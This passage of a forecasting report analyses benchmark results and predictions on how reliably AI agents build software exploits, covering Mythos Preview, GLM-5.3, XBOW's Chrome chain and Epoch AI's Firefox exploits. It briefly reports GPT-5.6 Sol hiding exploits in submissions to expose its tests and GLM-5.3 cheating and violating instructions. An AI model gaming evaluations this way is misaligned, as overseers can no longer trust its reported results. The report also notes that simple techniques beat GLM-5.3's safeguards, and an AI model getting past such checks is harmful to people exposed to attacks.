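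However, the rise from 5% to 86% in finishing exploits is itself a jump. It could still come from steady improvement if finishing an exploit involves several smaller steps, but Anthropic's results do not break that part down further. Compounding therefore explains why the total rose more than either part did, but it is unclear whether it also explains the rise in each part.

### Why real stages are not independent

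Multiplying average success rates across stages can badly underestimate how many exploits a model will complete, because bugs differ in difficulty. If a model always succeeds at every stage on half the bugs and has a 20% chance per stage on the other half, its average success rate per stage is 60%. The formula would turn that into 8% of exploits finished, but the model would actually finish about 50%, nearly all of them on the easy half.

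The ExploitBench counts avoid this error because each step's rate covers only the bugs that reached the step before. Mythos Preview's rates multiply to exactly 18 of 41, but they describe only those bugs. The last step's rate, 18 of 21, applies to bugs that had already proved exploitable enough to get past the sandbox, and it would probably be lower on a random selection of bugs.

Agents can also retry a failed stage within the same run. A model with a 60% chance at each stage and three independent tries per stage would pass a given stage 94% of the time and finish 72% of five-stage exploits, compared with 8% if it had only one try per stage. This works only if the agent notices the failure and can restart the stage from a clean state. One of Fujiwara's agents couldn't restart cleanly because it had damaged the heap.

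One success can also make the next one easier. A model that can read any memory address can usually find the addresses it needs without a separate leak, so a strong primitive may complete two stages at once. Lee and Brumley tell the model that it can try for a higher ability without first achieving every lower one. But sometimes an agent builds a primitive that is too weak or unstable for the next step and has to redesign the exploit.

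Teams can make the final result depend less on any one agent's reliability by dividing up the work. *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026) describes how the security company XBOW built a complete attack on Chrome in August. The attack combined three bugs to get from an ordinary web page to code running outside the browser's sandbox. The team ran parallel efforts with narrower goals instead of asking one agent for the whole exploit. If an effort failed, the team lost only that part of the work and could keep any piece that succeeded.

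XBOW finished in six days, compared with two months for its first such attack. Dolan-Gavitt estimates that it would have taken four people six to nine months before language models. The estimate comes from a company describing its own product, but Google's $250,000 reward for the attack is good outside evidence that the attack worked.

Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes five more multi-step attacks, on Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux. The company built them with an unreleased model in the months before October. The Chrome and Linux attacks ran code remotely, the Android one bypassed the lock screen, and the Windows one made the system unavailable. Long chains against well-defended software are therefore possible, even if a single attempt often fails. Estimating how often an attempt would succeed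 also requires knowing how many attempts Anthropic and XBOW abandoned.

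## Forecasts of reliable exploit building and how they have fared

Anthropic predicted on 22 May 2026 that models as capable as Mythos Preview would be widely available in 6 to 12 months. On a reasonable reading, this came true in a little over three months. People who expected slower progress have mostly been less accurate. But none of the forecasts below specifies a success rate, so their accuracy is weak evidence about when agents will build exploits reliably. Extrapolating from ExploitGym scores gives dates from July 2026 to 2034 for a 90% score, depending on which pair of models is used.

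### Dated forecasts since 2024

Many published statements about AI and exploits are warnings without a date or a number, so they are hard to prove wrong. In late 2025, Irregular wrote that models still could not carry out an intrusion by themselves. It said the models drifted from long plans, lost track of what they had learned about a network and recovered badly from dead ends. Irregular expressed "genuine uncertainty" about how long these limits would last and warned against relying on them. It also recalled that in mid-2024, when models failed even basic security tasks, many people saw AI's practical effect on hacking as distant or speculative.

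Two predictions from spring and early summer 2026 are more definite. Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, expected attackers to exploit more known but unpatched flaws over the following months. Pukar Hamal, head of SecurityPal AI, was sceptical, arguing in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) that China lacked the advanced chips and data to develop a competitive frontier model.

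| Date | Forecaster | Prediction | Score by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | Many commentators, according to Irregular | AI hacking is a distant or speculative concern | Wrong about exploits, if "distant" meant more than two years |
| 2025 | Anthropic | Growth in simulated thefts from smart contracts will level off eventually | It had not by May 2026, but there is no deadline |
| Late 2025 | Irregular | Some obstacles to automated intrusion may fall quickly | Too vague to score, but looks right |
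| 28 April 2026 | Chmura | Attacks on known, unpatched flaws will probably increase within months | Needs counts of real attacks |
| May 2026 | Wang and colleagues | More time could produce more exploits, and more complex ones | Right about the number |
| 22 May 2026 | Cheng and colleagues | Mythos-level models will be widely available in 6 to 12 months | Roughly right, about three months early |
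| 23 June 2026 | Hamal | China lacks the chips and data for a competitive frontier model | Too pessimistic about exploit building, though a gap remains |

Irregular's caution looks right given its later results. Within a year, GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% on the company's long simulated attacks, which test the planning and recovery that models had lacked.

The prediction about smart contracts, programs that hold and move cryptocurrency, shows how extrapolating a trend can produce forecasts that are too low or too high, though it doesn't concern memory corruption. Anthropic measured how much money its models could steal in simulation. Cheng and colleagues report that the total doubled every 1.1 months for models before Claude Opus 4.5 and every 0.7 months for later ones. On 12 contracts with recent flaws, Mythos Preview stole $35 million, counting the best of eight attempts, and was the only model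 to exploit all 12. Later models have little left to steal on that set, so growth there will level off even if models keep improving.

### Anthropic's prediction of 22 May

Cheng and colleagues gave no probability and did not define "Mythos-level" or "widely available", so whether their prediction came true depends on how those terms are read. If public access in some form is enough, it came true after 18 days, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, though Fable has safeguards meant to prevent its use for hacking. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed in July. Mascellino (2026) reported in *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.6 Sol Cybersecurity Model, Restricts Early Access* that OpenAI had first limited the model to a small vetted group at the US government's request. In both cases, who could use the ability depended at least as much on the developers' restrictions as on the technology.

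The stricter reading requires that anyone be able to use the ability, whether or not the developer wants them to. GLM-5.3 is the best candidate for meeting that requirement. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Z.ai announced the model in mid-August but delayed releasing the weights by about two weeks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then released them under the permissive MIT licence. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. They concluded on 29 September that models like Mythos Preview had arrived.

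*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk 2026) lists results from Anthropic's tests that support this. The Chinese model GLM-5.3 built a complete ExploitBench exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. On 100 tasks based on OSS-Fuzz projects, GLM-5.3 achieved a full control-flow hijack in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%. Neither difference is large enough to rule out chance. Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3's predecessor, scored zero on the OSS-Fuzz tasks. Anthropic takes this as a sign that GLM-5.3 has crossed a threshold, but that conclusion rests on only four successes.

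Z.ai's own figures are less favourable to GLM-5.3. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* credits it with 130 completed ExploitGym tasks in six-hour runs, while Mythos Preview completed 157 in two-hour runs. On ExploitBench, Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 78.0% for Mythos 5. OpenAI's comparison table also lists 78.0% for Mythos 5, and 74.2% for Mythos Preview. If Z.ai used the same measure as OpenAI, GLM-5.3 was about 20 points behind Mythos Preview on the benchmark where Anthropic found them nearly level. Anthropic's measure may be different, because it counted only finished exploits and the other percentages probably include partial progress.

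Anthropic made the prediction, ran the tests and announced that it had come true, and it competes with Z.ai, so outside evidence is valuable. Fasano and colleagues cite a September assessment by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. This finding compares GLM-5.3 with other open-weight models, not with Mythos Preview. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular saw the model succeed in some multistage attacks and, in a separate evaluation, violate its instructions.

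On balance, the prediction had roughly come true by the end of August. That was earlier than the predicted 6 to 12 months from 22 May, which runs from November 2026 to May 2027.

A forecast based on how long open models take to catch up would have been more accurate. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In July, CAISI similarly judged GLM-5.2 comparable in cyber capability to Opus 4.6, released in February. Adding 4 to 7 months to Mythos Preview's announcement on 7 April gives August to November, and GLM-5.3's weights came out near the start of that range. The same gap would put an open-weight match for GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. These estimates are rough, because AISI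 measured general cyber skills and Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically on security tasks.

Models with Mythos-level ability are not yet reliable. Both models failed about seven of every eight ExploitBench attempts in Anthropic's test. Mythos Preview's 14% success rate in that test is well below its 24% to 36% in Lee and Brumley's runs, so the conditions or scoring probably changed. Mythos 5 succeeded in 132 of 410 attempts (32%). If Anthropic used the same setup for Mythos 5 as in that test, Mythos 5 succeeded more than twice as often as Mythos Preview. The gain is much smaller when measured against Lee and Brumley's figures for Mythos Preview.

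### Six Firefox releases at about $1,000 each

Cheng and colleagues also predicted that exploit building would require far less expertise. Epoch AI tested something close to this by imitating an unsophisticated attacker with a limited budget. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), GLM-5.3 worked from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. For each release, the model had only the information available on the release date and up to 48 hours, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours.

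GLM-5.3 built working exploits for all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each exploit was a web page that read a file from the visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker, and the victim only had to open the page. The computing cost about $1,000 per version. In early 2026, Anthropic had spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts with Opus 4.6 and got two exploits, in a test environment without the browser's outer defences.

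The $1,000 leaves out most of what Epoch AI spent. Building a realistic offline environment and running preliminary tests brought the total for Firefox to more than $100,000, or about $17,000 per version. An attacker starting from scratch would also pay some of that cost and would need the skill to build such a setup. Once the setup exists, further exploits are cheap, and another attacker could reuse it.

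Even if the six attempts were independent, succeeding in all six would be reasonably consistent with a true success rate of only about 61%. They were not fully independent, because the attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a separate, unpublished flaw. Epoch AI reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. Similar attacks on Chrome failed, although Epoch AI spent about another $100,000 on them. Ament and colleagues think better prompts or stronger open models might succeed against Chrome.

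The study also counts releases rather than individual bugs. A release can contain several fixes, and the model needs only one that it can turn into an exploit. In Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox patches (44%). GLM-5.3's 100% therefore does not mean that it was better at building exploits than Mythos Preview. However, the share of releases that an attacker can break matters more to Firefox users, and Epoch AI's result is strong evidence that this share was high in autumn 2026.

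### Extending the ExploitGym scores

Someone who wants a date for reliable exploit building might draw a line through past scores and extend it. Percentages are awkward for this, because a rising straight line eventually passes 100%. The usual solution is to convert each score p into log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)).

A score of 50% becomes 0 and a score of 90% becomes 2.2. Each increase of 1 multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7 and is assumed to take as much effort near the top of the scale as near the bottom.

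Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, exploited 1.7% of the bugs in Wang and colleagues' test, or −4.1 in log-odds. Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, exploited 17.5%, or −1.6, a rise of 2.5 in about two months. Reaching 90%, or 2.2, would require a further rise of about 3.7. At the same pace, that would take three months, until early July. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, scored 30.3%.

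Other pairs of models give very different dates. The table dates GPT-6 Astra to 1 September, when OpenAI reported the model's browser attack. "Later" means the scores in OpenAI's announcements from June onwards.

| Models | Scores | Series | Rise in log-odds per month | Line reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | 1.7% to 17.5% | Original | 1.26 | July 2026 |
| Opus 4.6 to GPT-6 Astra | 1.7% to 42.4% | Mixed | 0.55 | January 2027 |
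| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | 30.3% to 42.4% | Later | 0.30 | May 2027 |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra | 26.0% to 42.4% | Later | 0.17 | Autumn 2027 |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber to GPT-6 Astra | 39.5% to 42.4% | Later | 0.05 | 2030 |
| Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 | 28.4% to 30.4% | Later | 0.03 | 2034 |

Some of these rows deserve little weight. GPT-5.5-Cyber is a specialized model, so comparing it with a general one understates OpenAI's progress. The difference between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 is small enough that it could be chance. The choice of release date also matters when two models came out close together. For example, counting Sol from its preview on 26 June moves the date in its row from May to July 2027.

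The line from Opus 4.6 to Astra may be less misleading than it looks, although it mixes two series, which would normally be a reason to discard it. Z.ai's figure for Mythos 5 in six-hour runs is 247 tasks, or 27.5% of the full set, close to the 28.4% in OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI's later scores therefore probably come from runs of about six hours. Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing from extra time, so its score would have been about the same in runs of that length.

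That line has a different problem because progress wasn't steady. About two-thirds of the rise took place between February and April. From Mythos Preview to Astra, the pace was at most 0.26 a month, a fifth of the earlier pace, and using Mythos Preview's longer runs would make it slower still. The record isn't a straight line even in log-odds, so no single slope is a good basis for a forecast.

The two remaining lines, from Sol and from GPT-5.5, reach 90% between May and autumn 2027. Both end at the same model, so they are not independent, and one unusually strong or weak release would move the dates by months. Even if the 90% forecast is correct, it is for a fairly easy task, in which the agent receives a known bug and an input that triggers it. The main scores also come from runs with the defences off. With the defences on, Mythos Preview had confirmed successes on only 5% of the bugs.

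### The unknown maximum score

These projections all assume that a perfect model could exploit every bug in ExploitGym. If only 60–70% of the bugs allow code execution with the defences off, as the benchmark's makers privately estimated, no model could score 90%.

A lower maximum also means that models are closer to it. If only 65% of the bugs can be exploited, Sol's 30.3% is 47% of the possible score and Astra's 42.4% is 65%. Repeating the log-odds calculation with those numbers and a target of 90% of the exploitable bugs moves the target date from May 2027 to late December 2026. A limit of 60% gives late November 2026, and a limit of 70% gives mid-January 2027.

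Not knowing the highest achievable score can therefore mislead a forecaster in two ways. Before models reach that score, they seem further from mastering the test than they are. As they approach it, their scores flatten, and the forecaster may conclude that they have stopped improving when they have only run out of exploitable bugs.

Past results give only a lower bound on how many of the bugs models can exploit. The paper's models exploited 239 between them, but Mythos 5 later solved 247 by itself, and Astra solved about 380, if OpenAI used the full set. Publishing separate scores for the kernelCTF bugs would help because people have already exploited all of those, so the maximum is known to be 100%, although models may have read the published solutions.

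### Forecasts based on human working time

Time horizons measure the length of task that a model can complete, in skilled human working time, so they don't depend on a fixed set of bugs. The AI Security Institute's horizons are about 14 hours with a large token budget and two hours with a small one. They are measured at an 80% success rate, which makes them more relevant to reliability than a benchmark's best score. But they cover CTF tasks that mix binary exploitation with other skills. They are also useful only if human time is a good measure of difficulty for a model, which is doubtful for exploits. Fujiwara's agents did much better on ordinary programs than on the heap, where the difficulty came largely from memory they could not see.

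XBOW estimated that its attack on Chrome would once have taken four people six to nine months, or roughly 3,800 to 5,800 working hours. To reach that length from the 14-hour horizon, a forecast has to extrapolate eight or nine doublings. With the large budget, the horizon doubled every 40 to 50 days, so this would take about 11 to 14 months from the date of the 14-hour estimate. Changing only the budget, to the small one, lengthens the forecast to between two and almost three years, because the horizon starts at two hours and doubles every 67 to 91 days.

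XBOW finished its attack in August 2026, sooner than either calculation suggests. This is consistent with both calculations because the horizon applies to one agent that succeeds four times in five, while XBOW's team divided the work among many agents and could discard failures. A horizon forecast is therefore a poor guide to when a determined team will first complete a task.

Horizons also depend on what counts as success. The evaluation organization METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon on software tasks, which are not attacks, and found that the result depended heavily on how it scored cheating. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same standard harness. Counting such runs as successes gives a longer horizon than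 counting them as failures. The choice is especially awkward in a hacking test because breaking the test environment is itself a kind of hacking.

### Demonstrations and real attacks

Anthropic's October attack chains confirm that the strongest models can do what forecasters predicted. Anthropic reports that the Chrome and Safari attacks needed one click from the victim and that the Linux attack needed no user action. The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026) describes all five chains as lab tests and says the reported flaws now have patches.

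The five chains raise the estimate of the hardest task a model can do, but they can't be turned into a success rate. Anthropic's study of recently patched bugs is more useful for estimating one because it also reports failures. Besides its eight Firefox exploits, Mythos Preview produced full attacks from 8 of 21 Windows kernel patches (38%), and each attack gave an ordinary user complete control of the system. A forecaster should give more weight to those two rates than to the October attacks, even though the October attacks are more impressive.

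Published counts can also be misleading. Mythos Preview made 181 successful attempts to exploit Firefox flaws that Opus 4.6 had found, but these did not involve 181 different bugs. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, which calls the announcement of Mythos Preview a "barrage of hair-raising anecdotes", says that the model turned flaws it had found itself into 181 usable attacks.

Forecasts about harm are harder to score than forecasts about ability. According to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model more than a month after Z.ai released its weights, and he considers this a point against banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but attackers who run a model on their own computers leave no record with its developer,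 and investigators may not be able to tell which model wrote an exploit. It also doesn't settle Chmura's prediction, which covered attacks on unpatched flaws made with any tools.

A deeper disagreement is whether better exploits would change much by themselves. Anthropic argues that when attackers target recently patched flaws, writing the exploit has historically been the step most limited by scarce expertise, although attackers must still find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe thinks that most of the criminal economy isn't held back by any one task. On this view, the greater danger is a privately run agent that helps with many ordinary steps, and models weaker than Mythos Preview may already be good enough for that. If Anthropic is right, progress on exploits is a fairly direct warning of more attacks on unpatched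 software, but Saxe's view implies that attacks could increase well before agents build exploits reliably.
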